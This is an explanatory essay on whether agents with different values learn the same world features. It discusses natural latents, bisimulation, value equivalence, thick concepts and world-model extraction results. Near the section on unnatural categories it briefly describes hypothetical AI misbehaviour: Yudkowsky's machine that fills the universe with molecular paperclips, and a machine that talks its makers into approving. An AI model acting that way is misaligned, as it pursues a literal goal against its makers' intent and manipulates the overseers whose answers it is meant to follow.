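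In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asked whether transducers that behave almost alike must have almost the same internal structure. A transducer is a model with hidden states that receives an action, produces an output with some probability and moves to a new state. Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar structure in general, even for some simple kinds of behaviour. Cifuentes did find a guarantee for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose updates are linear maps. If a finite-dimensional linear transducer can produce a target behaviour, then the smallest linear transducer for any close enough behaviour maps onto the smallest one for the target, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds, under mild extra conditions, for predictive transducers, whose states contain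 no more information about the future than the past record does.

This makes the argument depend less on perfect agreement. But "behaviour" here includes the response to every possible sequence of actions, so A and B would have to agree closely about the results of actions that only one of them would ever take. It is also unclear how far the result applies to trained networks. Cifuentes reports that experiments have partly confirmed the predictive structure in them but have not yet found the linear structure.

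The agents must also divide the world into the same parts. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always either both on the positive side of a line or both on the negative side. If the observables are the two positions, either one reveals the side. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world, and that it makes no difference how an agent describes things within each local patch. One of the critics objected that the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable thing to track and isn't local. Wentworth's reply seems good enough for two agents of similar size with similar senses, such as two people, but it is less reassuring for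 a person and a system that receives its data in a very different form.

Finally, there may be no natural latent to share. An exact one exists only when X₁ and X₂ each determine some quantity with certainty and are independent given that quantity. Suppose half the rooms have food, and a smell in the corridor and a sound through the wall each indicate whether a room has food, but each is wrong one time in five, independently of the other. Food mediates between the smell and the sound, but either clue alone leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the food, and the bound becomes 1.44 bits. That bound is useless because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. Hundreds of separate smells and sounds would solve the problem, as the 1,000 flips do for Carol.

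Much of what people care about may be closer to the single smell. For example, a face and a voice each give only partial evidence that someone is in pain. A reader of the forum version raised this difficulty, noting that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a weaker kind of natural latent that can remain uncertain even when both observables are known, but it gave less satisfying guarantees. They then thought they had proved that the stronger kind exists whenever the weaker kind does, but the proof had a fatal flaw and they left the question open.

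### Computable is not the same as singled out

Even when every condition holds, A learns only that Λᴬ is *some* function of Λᴮ. B's latent may be X₁ itself, with every detail included, so even a photograph of the room would pass the test. The theorem guarantees only that B's model contains the information, not that the information is easy to extract or that B uses it.

Chan and colleagues had made this objection to the earlier results on natural abstractions, using an example from cryptography. A one-way permutation scrambles a message so that each scrambled version has exactly one original, but nobody can feasibly recover it. The original and the scrambled version are equivalent in information-theoretic terms, but in practice someone who has only the scrambled version knows nothing useful. Wentworth agreed completely and said that the encoding of abstractions had become the main focus of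 the work, but the 2025 theorem still doesn't cover it.

The theorem also treats a natural latent as a single lump. In the four rooms, the natural latent is food and shelter together, and B could store the same information as "food" and "match", where match is 1 if food and shelter are both present or both absent. B can work out shelter from these, so the theorem is satisfied. But a watcher who adopts B's features to learn A's values will run into trouble. The best possible fit to rooms 2, 3 and 4 is

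worth = 0.2 + 0.6 × food − 0.2 × match

which is exactly right for those three rooms and gives 0.6 for room 1, where the true figure is 1.0. The watcher would expect A to prefer room 2 to room 1, although room 1 has everything that room 2 has and a roof as well. For inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards, it isn't enough to have the right information if it comes in the wrong pieces. Chan and colleagues noted the same gap in more general terms: the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once, and nothing in it supported premise 3, that this information comes in separate, discrete features.

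### One set of features or a small family

John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, people and machines will all converge on one definitive set of abstractions. In the "useful" version, different agents use different good abstractions, but there are few enough of these that a capable system that searches widely will probably find the ones people use.

The useful version is easier to believe for agents with different values. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from a few examples after moving somewhere cold. Similarly, A may not have "quiet" on its list because A has never needed it, but could still learn it quickly. The watcher then has to find out which features a person uses as well as how much each one counts, which is more work than on the unique version but still manageable if there are few candidate features.

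The theorem is more consistent with a family of feature sets than with a single set. For fixed X₁ and X₂, any two natural latents are functions of each other, so the natural latent is unique up to relabelling. But the world contains many pairs of observables, and each pair may have its own natural latent. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* describes condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat that deals with many latents at once. Each latent is labelled with the observables it helps to explain. A model's score on a group of observables compares the total information in all the latents that contribute to the group with the information in the group itself. A model that scores well on every group keeps each piece of information only where it is needed.

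The summary's main example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. The latents that score well are the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share. If two agents both have perfect scores, each latent of one agent is a function of the other agent's corresponding latent and any of the other agent's latents that help explain a wider set of observables. The agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result.

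Condensation can separate food from shelter if the observables also include a smell in the corridor that always means food and a view from the garden that shows whether the room has a roof. The smell has only food in common with the two looks inside, and the view has only shelter in common with them. Two agents with perfect scores must then have food and shelter as separate features. Without the garden view, "match" can again take the place of shelter.

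Whether two agents learn different features thus depends on what they set out to explain. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Abram Demski compares a condensed model to a data structure designed to answer a particular set of questions, which the theory calls the given variables. To learn the same features, two agents have to start from the same set of questions, though they need not give the same answers to all of them. An agent that doesn't care about shelter has little reason to include the view from the garden among its given variables.

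### Would agents actually use natural latents?

Premise 4 has the least theoretical support. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive arguments for it, neither of which is a theorem. First, a natural latent is the smallest quantity that mediates, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one observable from another should tend to settle on it. Second, it is the largest redundant quantity, so a system that has to keep working when any one input fails should tend to track it. Both arguments apply to agents with any values, as long as they have the relevant prediction problem.

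In 2023, Chan and colleagues pointed out that no result showed that evolution or training would select for natural abstractions, or that the summaries would be small. Wentworth basically agreed, and admitted to having been overexcited in claiming earlier that the summaries were nearly proven to be small. The 2025 theorem leaves both gaps open because it is about translating between models that the agents already have.

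The newer theorem does make progress on another of their objections, that the mathematics mostly described what survives at infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise drowns it out long before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection as well. The newer theorem works for two observables at any distance and comes with error bounds. Someone still has to choose how far apart the observables should be, though, and a mechanic and an astronomer would choose differently.

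*A Rough and Incomplete Review of Some of John Wentworth's Research* found the technical ideas generally unimpressive, and a reply conceded that extending them to finite approximations had been harder than expected. Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. But when Chan and colleagues complained that nobody had yet run a major experiment on it, he could point only to some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits.

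## The argument that values decide which features are learned

Even if every agent has to predict some part of the world, its values may determine which part. An agent that wants only food can ignore roofs and put the saved effort into telling fresh food from stale. Reinforcement learning has exact definitions of what an agent can safely ignore. By these definitions, only some differences in values change the features an agent needs.

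### Merging rooms that pay the same

A *state abstraction* is a rule that treats several situations as one because the differences between them do not matter for some purpose. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of someone walking down a wide, empty hallway to the exit at the far end. Only the distance along the hallway matters, so all positions at the same distance can count as one. A visitor who came to see the pictures on the left wall would also need to know their position across the hallway.

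*Bisimulation* is a strict rule of this kind. It merges situations s and s′ if, for every action a,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every class C of merged situations.

Situations in the same class must give the same reward now and have the same chance of leading to each class next. This definition looks circular because it mentions the classes it is supposed to produce. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe how to find the classes by starting with all situations in one class, then repeatedly splitting any class whose members differ in reward or in where they lead.

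Suppose the next room is equally likely to be any of the four, whatever the agent does. The rooms then all have the same probabilities for what comes next, so only their rewards can distinguish them.

| Weights (food, shelter) | Worth of rooms 1, 2, 3, 4 | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |
| (10, 1) | 11, 10, 1, 0 | all separate |
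| (1, 10) | 11, 1, 10, 0 | all separate |
| (−10, −1) | −11, −10, −1, 0 | all separate |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1, 1, 0 | {1}, {2, 3}, {4} |

An agent that cares only about food and one that cares only about shelter each need two classes of room, but knowing a room's class in one division gives no information about its class in the other. The agents with weights (10, 1), (1, 10) and (−10, −1) want very different things, yet all three need to distinguish all four rooms. Zero weights and ties merge rooms, but other differences in weight or sign do not. Ties are easily broken, since changing (1, 1) to (1, 1.01) separates rooms 2 and 3, so in practice zero weights matter most.

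Agents with exactly opposite values would merge the same situations in every world, because reversing the sign of all rewards doesn't change which rewards are equal. For example, a driver who avoids collisions and one with exactly the reverse weights would merge the same traffic situations.

If rain spoils unsheltered food overnight, an agent with weights (1, 0) that stays in one room must still distinguish room 1 from room 2, even though it puts no weight on shelter. It needs three classes, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. If new food might appear in any room, it would need to keep all four separate again. The more such connections a world has, the less an agent can ignore, whatever it wants.

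Abel also reviews looser rules, under which sign can matter. One of them merges situations that have the same best action and the same value when the agent acts well. For example, one corridor might lead left to ten loaves and right to five, while another leads left to ten and right to none. An agent that wants bread goes left in both and gets ten loaves, so it can merge the corridors. An agent that wants to avoid bread goes right in both, but ends up with five loaves in one and none in the other, so it has to keep them apart.

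### World models that are wrong where it doesn't matter

*Value equivalence* applies the same idea to world models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should fit its model to the use it will make of it. A model here consists of rewards r and probabilities for what happens next. The agent uses it to update an estimate v of how good each situation is:

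new v(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ v(s′)

Here a is the action the agent's policy chooses, s′ is the next situation according to the model, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if this update always gives the same result with both models.

An agent that cares only about food could use a model in which every room has a roof, so that the next room is always 1 or 3, with equal probability. The model is false, but it gives the right probability of food, one half, and nothing else affects the agent's estimates. With γ = 0.9, a room with food has a value of 5.5 and a room without it 4.5, under both this model and the true one. An agent that cares only about shelter would use the same model to value a sheltered room at 10, when the true value is 5.5. But it could safely use a different false model, in which every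 room has food.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left, so fewer inaccurate models will work for an agent with many goals. They also compared small models trained for value equivalence with equally small ones trained to predict what happens next, on tasks such as navigating a grid and balancing a pole on a cart. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models did better, especially when the models were very small. They argue that value equivalence also underlies MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess without access to the rules.

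These results show that an agent can do well with a model fitted to its own reward, but not that every agent will end up with one. Bisimulation and value equivalence define what an agent is free to leave out, so an agent with plenty of memory could keep the roofs in its model anyway.

### When there is only one bit to spend

Limited capacity gives agents with different values a reason to learn different features. Suppose the agent with weights (10, 1) has only one bit to describe a room, so it can only sort the four rooms into two groups. Food and shelter each have a variance of ¼ when all rooms are equally likely, so the variance in reward is 100 × ¼ = 25 from food and 1 × ¼ = 0.25 from shelter. If the agent uses its bit for food, it captures 25/25.25, or 99 per cent, of the variance in reward. The agent with weights (1, 10) does equally well by using its bit for shelter.

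Which bit the first agent knows affects how well it chooses. Suppose it must choose between two of the rooms, picked at random. If it knows only which rooms have food, it loses 0.17 on average compared with always choosing the better room. If it knows only which have shelter, it loses 3.17.

Much the same is true of agents A and B. A gives food a weight of 0.8 and shelter a weight of 0.2, and B does the reverse. With one bit each, A encodes food, which captures 94 per cent of the variance, and B encodes shelter, so they have no feature in common even though both care about food and shelter. If they had two bits each, they would describe the rooms identically.

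When the weights are nearly equal, the agent may learn a feature that neither A nor B uses. With weights (1, 1), the best single distinction is between room 1 and the other three, or equally between room 4 and the rest. Either captures 67 per cent of the variance, against 50 per cent for food or shelter alone. If the agent separated room 1, its one feature would be "has everything". These two distinctions are the best whenever both weights are positive and the larger is less than about 1.37 times the smaller.

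Even without a fixed limit, an agent may be willing to accept small losses. Ferns and colleagues call bisimulation "too stringent" because a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two situations. They replace it with a distance:

d(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions a, of c_R |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T × (distance between what follows s and what follows s′)

The constants c_R and c_T set how much each part counts. In the main version, the distance between futures depends on how far apart the possible next situations are. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) points out that a difference in what happens next affects such distances only through the rewards it leads to. In the four rooms, where the futures are all the same, only the reward part is left. If we rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1 and set c_R to 1, then for weights (10,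 1) rooms 1 and 2 are 0.09 apart and rooms 1 and 3 are 0.91 apart. An agent with these weights that merges all rooms within 0.1 of each other will sort them by food alone, and one with weights (1, 10) will sort them by shelter alone. So a difference in weights alone can lead two agents to different features if they merge rooms that are close but not identical.

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) works out the same trade-off for an agent that is still learning about its environment. In one example, the agent faces many separate problems at once, and the reward for problem n is at most 1/n. A standard learning method works toward solving all of them, although the later ones hardly affect the total reward. The paper's algorithm instead looks for the model that keeps the least information about the environment while its expected error in value stays below a chosen limit. In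 this example, that should mean learning the early problems and ignoring the rest. An agent whose largest rewards came from the last problems would keep information about those instead.

People seem to simplify in a similar way when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, score a simplified picture of a task as

value of the representation = how well a plan based on it works in the real task − how many elements it contains

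In one experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view, and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the formula. A further test used new mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the plan but were far from the best path. The formula also predicted which obstacles people remembered in that test. This is good evidence that goals affect what people keep in mind for a minute or so. It is weaker evidence about the features they have learned, since someone who overlooked an obstacle could surely have recognised it if asked to look.

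The same kind of simplification can mislead anyone who judges people's values by what they do. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) discusses a driver overtaking another car. A driver who thinks only about the car being passed may hit one in the passing lane, even if they want to avoid collisions as much as other drivers do.

### What an agent goes and looks at

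Values also affect which features an agent learns by affecting what evidence it collects. A person who loves mushrooms will handle hundreds of them and learn to tell apart kinds that look the same to most people.

But this doesn't always favour the valued feature. If A is free to move around the four rooms, it will soon spend all its time in rooms 1 and 2, which both have food and differ only in shelter. A system that learned to predict A's observations, and could store only one bit, would use it to record shelter, which A cares about less than food. So to predict which features an agent will learn, we need to know what it wants, what varies in the places it goes to get it, and whether it learns from reward or from prediction.

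### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version of the view that features depend on the agent. It proposes that an animal's Umwelt, which covers what it can sense, understand and act on, determines what it represents. The animal's goals help shape its Umwelt, along with its senses, body, local environment and available energy. An artificial network's Umwelt depends on its design, training data and objective. Two systems should therefore share features only where these constraints overlap. For example, two people may agree about what counts as a face but differ over finer details of identity, and a fly will share much less with either of them.

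Bosch and colleagues disagree with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis mainly about how to interpret differences between systems' features. If all capable systems are approaching one best description of the world, a feature that only some of them have looks like an error or incomplete learning. They argue that many differences are systematic and useful. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that serve as a star compass, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. In humans, experience with reading, cars or Pokémon can produce brain regions specialised for them. Many image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, and networks trained on different tasks learn different representations.

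This evidence makes a single best description look unlikely, at least for animals. It is weaker evidence about values, because most of it concerns senses and experience. A moth and a person differ in too many ways for us to say how much of the difference in their features is due to what they want. Bosch and colleagues also list differences between networks that start from different random numbers. Such networks can have the same design, data and objective, so those differences look more like the noise that the rival view predicts. Their point about training tasks is the most relevant, but they make it only in passing. Experiments that change only the goal would settle the matter.

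Bosch and colleagues attribute the strong agreement between existing models to their common origin. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the networks, so the models all share a human Umwelt. They propose testing this by comparing models that have much more varied data, designs and objectives.

This argument is compatible with some features being universal. Echoes, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different signals, but all of them can reveal a solid object that blocks the way, and perhaps every animal represents such objects. On this account, the feature is common because every animal has to get around obstacles, not because all minds converge on one ideal model of the world. The reason hardly matters for establishing whether two agents share a feature, but it matters more for predicting what a new kind of agent will represent, such as one that has no body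 and so no obstacles to get around.

They also doubt that the differences would disappear if every system had enough capacity and data, and say that a bee with a bigger brain would still not have human representations. In the four-room example, whether the differences disappear seems to depend on the weights. A second bit removes the difference between A and B, but an agent with no use for shelter gains nothing by using its second bit for roofs.

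### Concepts whose boundaries seem to depend on values

Anyone can tell what counts as food or shelter. It is harder to tell what counts as cruel, because a surgeon and a torturer may both cause pain with a knife, and a cruel remark may cause no physical pain. Health is also hard to identify, because whether a body is healthy seems to depend partly on what people want to be able to do with it. Philosophers call words like "cruel", "honest" and "rude" *thick concepts*, because they seem to both describe and evaluate.

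Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs a well-known argument about them that the philosopher John McDowell published in 1981. McDowell was arguing against the view that someone who calls an act cruel does two separate things, which are to notice a feature that is there anyway and to disapprove of it. In the terms used here, the feature is φ and the disapproval is a negative w. The argument then runs:

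1. If the two parts are separate, an outsider could learn the feature without the disapproval.
2. The outsider could then predict which new acts a community would call cruel, without even trying to understand why its members mind.
3. For at least some concepts of this kind, that is not plausible.
4. So for those concepts, the two parts are not separate.

If McDowell is right, such concepts are *shapeless*, meaning that no one could state what the acts they cover have in common without adopting the evaluative point of view.

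Step 3 rests on an intuition, and Blomberg thinks the whole argument is remarkably weak for something philosophers invoke so often. Its conclusion is also weaker than it first seems. McDowell says an outsider need not find it difficult to predict a community's use of a word without sharing its admiration or disapproval, but the outsider must try to make sense of that attitude. A bully can have a very good sense of what humiliates people and enjoy it. So even if the argument succeeds, it follows only that an agent with the concept of cruelty must model what people care about as well as what they physically do, not that the agent must care about cruelty itself.

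Richard Hare replied that a hard-bitten person could recognise kindness, and predict what others would call kind, without valuing it. Blomberg objects that this misses McDowell's point, since McDowell had already granted that the outsider need not share the value. Bernard Williams held that an observer has to grasp the point of the value in imagination, but Blomberg finds it unclear how this differs from accepting the value. The difference seems clear enough for an artificial system, which could predict people's reactions in detail and give them no weight in its choices.

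Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue against shapelessness itself. They start from the way descriptive facts change our moral judgements. We may think somebody was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that this saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also led to many more deaths. People learn moral words from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If the cases had no pattern in common, the old ones would not help with the new. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe an act, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. Without a pattern, someone who had learned the right answer for 100 combinations would have to guess the other 924. People don't seem to be guessing, so there must be a pattern, and an outsider should be able to learn it too.

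Tsu (2013), however, concludes in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. Even if a pattern exists, an outsider may not be able to find it from the examples that insiders learn from. People may learn "funny" from a few jokes because they already find similar things funny. Someone with no sense of humour would have only the jokes to learn from, and could need far more of them.

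Blomberg also reports Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that models of learning in neural networks show how a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. If so, an agent could predict the use of "cruel" even if nobody could write down what cruel acts have in common. Prediction may therefore depend less on who is right about shapelessness than on whether the agent has enough examples and a reason to learn from them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument does not show that it has such a reason. An agent that never deals with people could safely ignore cruelty, just as a food-only agent can ignore roofs.

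Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, raises a different problem about cases that nobody has encountered yet. He calls a category *unnatural* if where people draw its boundary depends sensitively on exactly what they value. For example, one poison might destroy a kidney, and another might destroy most of the brain but leave the body breathing. Both destroy an organ, but many people would call only the second fatal, because they care much more about their brains. An agent that wanted to predict only breathing and heartbeat would have no reason to draw the line there.

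This problem remains even if there is a learnable pattern, because many patterns can fit the same examples but differ on new ones. Yudkowsky imagines training a machine to recognise paperclips and then setting it to make as many as possible. It classifies every training example correctly, then fills the universe with paperclips the size of molecules. Its makers would have said these were not real paperclips, but they had never considered the question. Such vagueness usually causes no trouble for an agent that only observes people, because most of the objects it meets are clearly paperclips or clearly not, but an agent that acts on the concept may create the doubtful cases itself.

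A natural remedy is for the machine to predict what its makers *would* say about each new object. If it understands them well enough, it may be right about the molecular paperclips without caring about paperclips. But a machine that pursues this prediction as its goal needs to know who counts as its makers and what counts as their answer, including whether a "yes" still counts if the machine talked them into it. Those boundaries also depend on what people value, so the machine has to learn them too.

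## What changes when one agent must serve many goals

An agent that only ever wants food can ignore roofs, but few agents have only one goal. Someone who wants lunch at noon will want a dry bed at midnight, and a description of the rooms that only helps them find lunch won't help them find the bed. Perhaps two agents come to encode the same features of the world mainly because each has many goals, even if they have no goals in common.

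Having many goals is different from having one goal with many parts. Someone who wants food at noon and shelter at midnight first has weights of (1, 0) and later (0, 1), and needs to tell all four rooms apart. An agent whose weights were always the average, (½, ½), could merge rooms 2 and 3, because they would be worth the same to it.

### A maze with one goal, then two

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze to show how little an agent with one goal may need to know. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The value of a place is γ^d, where d is its distance from the goal and γ is the discount factor. Two places equally far from the goal have the same value, so you can't tell from the agent's values which of them a given move leads to.

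Suppose the four rooms form a ring, in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, with a door between each pair of neighbours. With γ = 0.9, arriving in each room is worth this much:

| Room | Goal is room 1 | Goal is room 2 | Goal is room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

An agent in room 4 that wants to reach room 1 can go through room 2 or room 3. It values both doors at 0.9, and would still do so if somebody switched where they led. If the agent sometimes wants to reach room 2 instead, the door to room 2 is worth 1 and the door to room 3 is worth 0.81 for that goal, so it can no longer treat them alike. But a second goal in room 4 would not help, because rooms 2 and 3 are also equally far from room 4. An extra goal adds information only if it requires the agent to distinguish places that it could treat alike under the first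 goal.

### From regulators to world models

The idea that success requires a model is much older than these experiments. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a regulator, such as a thermostat, must have the same structure as the system it regulates if it is as successful and as simple as possible. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objected that their proof shows only that the best regulator, if it has no needless randomness, always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. By this standard, a device that copied its input to its output could count as a model.

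In Wentworth's revised theorem, the regulator makes an observation and stores a summary of it before knowing which "game" it will play. Later it receives more information, which determines the game, and then it acts. The theorem assumes that the regulator plays every game as well as possible while storing as little as possible. It also assumes that the games are varied enough that whenever two first observations justify different beliefs about the system, the best play differs in at least one game.

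Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to the complete set of probabilities that the first observation justifies. Two observations call for the same play in every game exactly when they justify the same probabilities. The memory must therefore distinguish observations that justify different probabilities, and a minimal memory makes no other distinctions.

The variety condition is demanding. Suppose an agent glimpses a room in the morning and learns only in the evening whether it will need food or a roof. It must remember something about both. But it has to distinguish a 60 per cent chance of food from a 70 per cent chance only if it sometimes faces a gamble worth taking at 70 per cent but not at 60. Also, no real agent plays perfectly with a minimal memory.

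In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) kept the agent's goal fixed and varied its environment. One of their examples is a doctor who must judge patients' risks, without further training, after moving to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. They proved that, in almost all such tasks, an observer who knew the agent's best decision after every change of a certain broad kind could reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence its utility. The observer does this by mixing different changes in varying proportions and noting where the agent's decision flips. They also allowed for imperfect agents, showing that if the agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall.

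Values can still affect what an agent learns, because the result applies only to variables that influence utility. An agent that wants only food would have to learn how rain and roofs affect food, but could ignore noise. Agents A and B, who both care about food and shelter, would need the same causal model however they weight the two. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and predictions, although *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions.

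In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Their goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads to a certain outcome with probability p, an observer can estimate p from the agent's choices with an error of at most

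√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a door opens half the time, and an agent achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on sequences of up to 50 sub-goals, an observer can estimate the door's probability of opening with an error of at most 0.11. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes sequences of about 5,600 sub-goals. To make the estimate, the observer repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two sub-goals that it can't pursue together. The agent probably attempts the one with the better chance of success, so its choices narrow down the door's probability of opening.

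Having a variety of goals is not enough to make an agent learn these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also proved that if the goals concern only what happens immediately after the agent's next action, it can handle all of them perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. For example, to be in room 2 after one step, the agent only has to know which door is most likely to lead there, not how likely.

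In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This is encouraging because every agent failed completely at some goals, and the theorem gives no guarantee for such agents.

Serving many goals and coping with changes to the world require different knowledge. If two properties of a room always change together, an agent with many goals can manage with their joint probabilities, but an agent that must cope with changes to the world needs to know which one causes the other.

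### Solving for the world

Letcher and colleagues studied agents that learn values for their actions without building an explicit world model. Such an agent stores a number Q(s, a, g) for how good it is to take action a in situation s when its goal is g. This number has to equal the average worth of the situations that the action may lead to:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(g, s′), where M(g, s′) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

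The sum is over all possible next situations s′. P is the probability of arriving in s′, r is the reward for arriving, and V is the value of continuing from there. Each goal gives one equation, and together the equations form the linear system MP = Q, where M has a row for each goal and a column for each situation. Someone who knows the agent's rewards, policy and Q-values can work out M, so P is the only unknown.

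The solution is unique if M has full rank, which here means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose two worlds, P and P′, both fit the agent's values. Then M(P − P′) = 0, so if M has full rank, P and P′ must be the same. If M has a lower rank, several worlds may fit, which is the problem of value equivalence again.

Without chance, each action leads to just one situation, so it is enough for the columns of M to differ. In the ring, goals in rooms 1 and 2 make them differ. With chance, different columns may not be enough. For example, a revolving door at the entrance might lead to room 1 with probability 9/19 and to room 4 with probability 10/19, which makes it worth 0.9 for either goal. A door that leads to room 2 with probability 9/19 and to room 3 with probability 10/19 is also worth 0.9 for either goal, although the two doors never lead to the same room. A third goal, in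 room 3, separates them, because for that goal the first door is worth 0.90 and the second 0.91. Three goals are enough for four rooms because the probabilities must add up to one.

Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite world without chance, a single goal is enough to identify the world for almost every reward. All-or-nothing rewards can be exceptions because they create ties. In a world with chance, almost every set of rewards is enough if there are at least as many goals as situations. More ways of pursuing one goal cannot always replace more goals. For any number of situations from four upwards, they found worlds that cannot be identified from the values of a single goal, even given those values for every policy and every discount.

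### How many goals it took

To extract a world model from an agent, the researchers usually start with a guess and adjust it until the agent's Q-values are consistent with it. Their first test used FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares divided into four rooms, which was small enough for them to solve for the model directly. They did ten training runs for each set-up, then used the extracted model to plan for two goals the agent had not trained on.

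| Version of FourRooms | What happens when the agent moves | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | It goes where it chose to go | 1 | Exact model |
| Windy | Half the time it goes 90 degrees to the left or right of its choice | 4 | Plans within about 1 per cent of the best |
| Teleporting | Four squares send it to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Plans within about 0.1 per cent of the best |

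The theorem requires up to 68 goals in the last case, so 20 is a good result. The setup helped in the other two cases. In the deterministic version, the single goal included a random penalty on every square, which broke the ties that an all-or-nothing goal would have left. In the windy version, the extraction method was given the constraint that the agent could only stay put or reach a neighbouring square.

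The second test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to move its fingertip to four positions, and its reward never depended directly on speed. Its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. The method probably works despite rough Q-values because it relies on how the values at one moment relate to those at the next. Plans made with the model were close to optimal for reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular speed of rotation.

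The agent needs to know the speed of the joints to predict when the fingertip will arrive, just as an agent whose food spoils in the rain needs to know whether there is a roof. Letcher and colleagues suggest more generally that agents trained on a few goals, each involving only some variables, tend to encode all the variables that those variables depend on. Agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's reward and the error in its extracted model was −0.98.

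### Two agents with the same mistakes

The most direct test of agents with different goals used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. One agent was trained with four positions as goals and the other with four velocities. The models extracted from them differed from each other by 0.00017 and from the true model by about 0.0072, which is about 42 times as much.

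The figures imply that about 99 per cent of the error was common to both models. If the errors had been unrelated, the models would have been about twice as far from each other as from the truth, because the researchers measured squared error and unrelated squared errors add up. Position goals and velocity goals evidently led to the same model of the world, including its errors, or at least to the same extracted model.

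The shared error could come from the experimental setup rather than from the world or the goals. The agents had the same network design and training settings, and the researchers used the same kind of network to extract both models. When the goals leave some details open, the simplest version of the method fills them in from its initial guess. Both MountainCar extractions started from nearly the same guess, that nothing moves. If the neural version also fills in details from its initial guess, some of the shared error comes from the extraction method rather than the agents. Repeating the extraction with a different kind of network would help settle this.

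When a watcher is trying to learn B's values, a mistake they share may do no harm, because the watcher needs to describe the rooms as B does, even if B is wrong about them. But if the common mistakes came from a common design, a machine is less likely than another person to share a person's mistakes.

### Seeing what is useful and seeing what is there

There is a similar argument about perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that evolution tunes perception to fitness rather than truth, so what we see is more like the icons on a computer screen than the machinery behind them. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs die if the water is either too salty or not salty enough. On Hoffman's view, the frog should evolve to see both kinds of bad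 water as the same. But if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it will go hungry unless it can tell the two kinds of water apart.

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered whether more fitness functions would produce accurate perception. They wrote that "there is no principled reason why" this would happen, but left the question open until somebody built the models.

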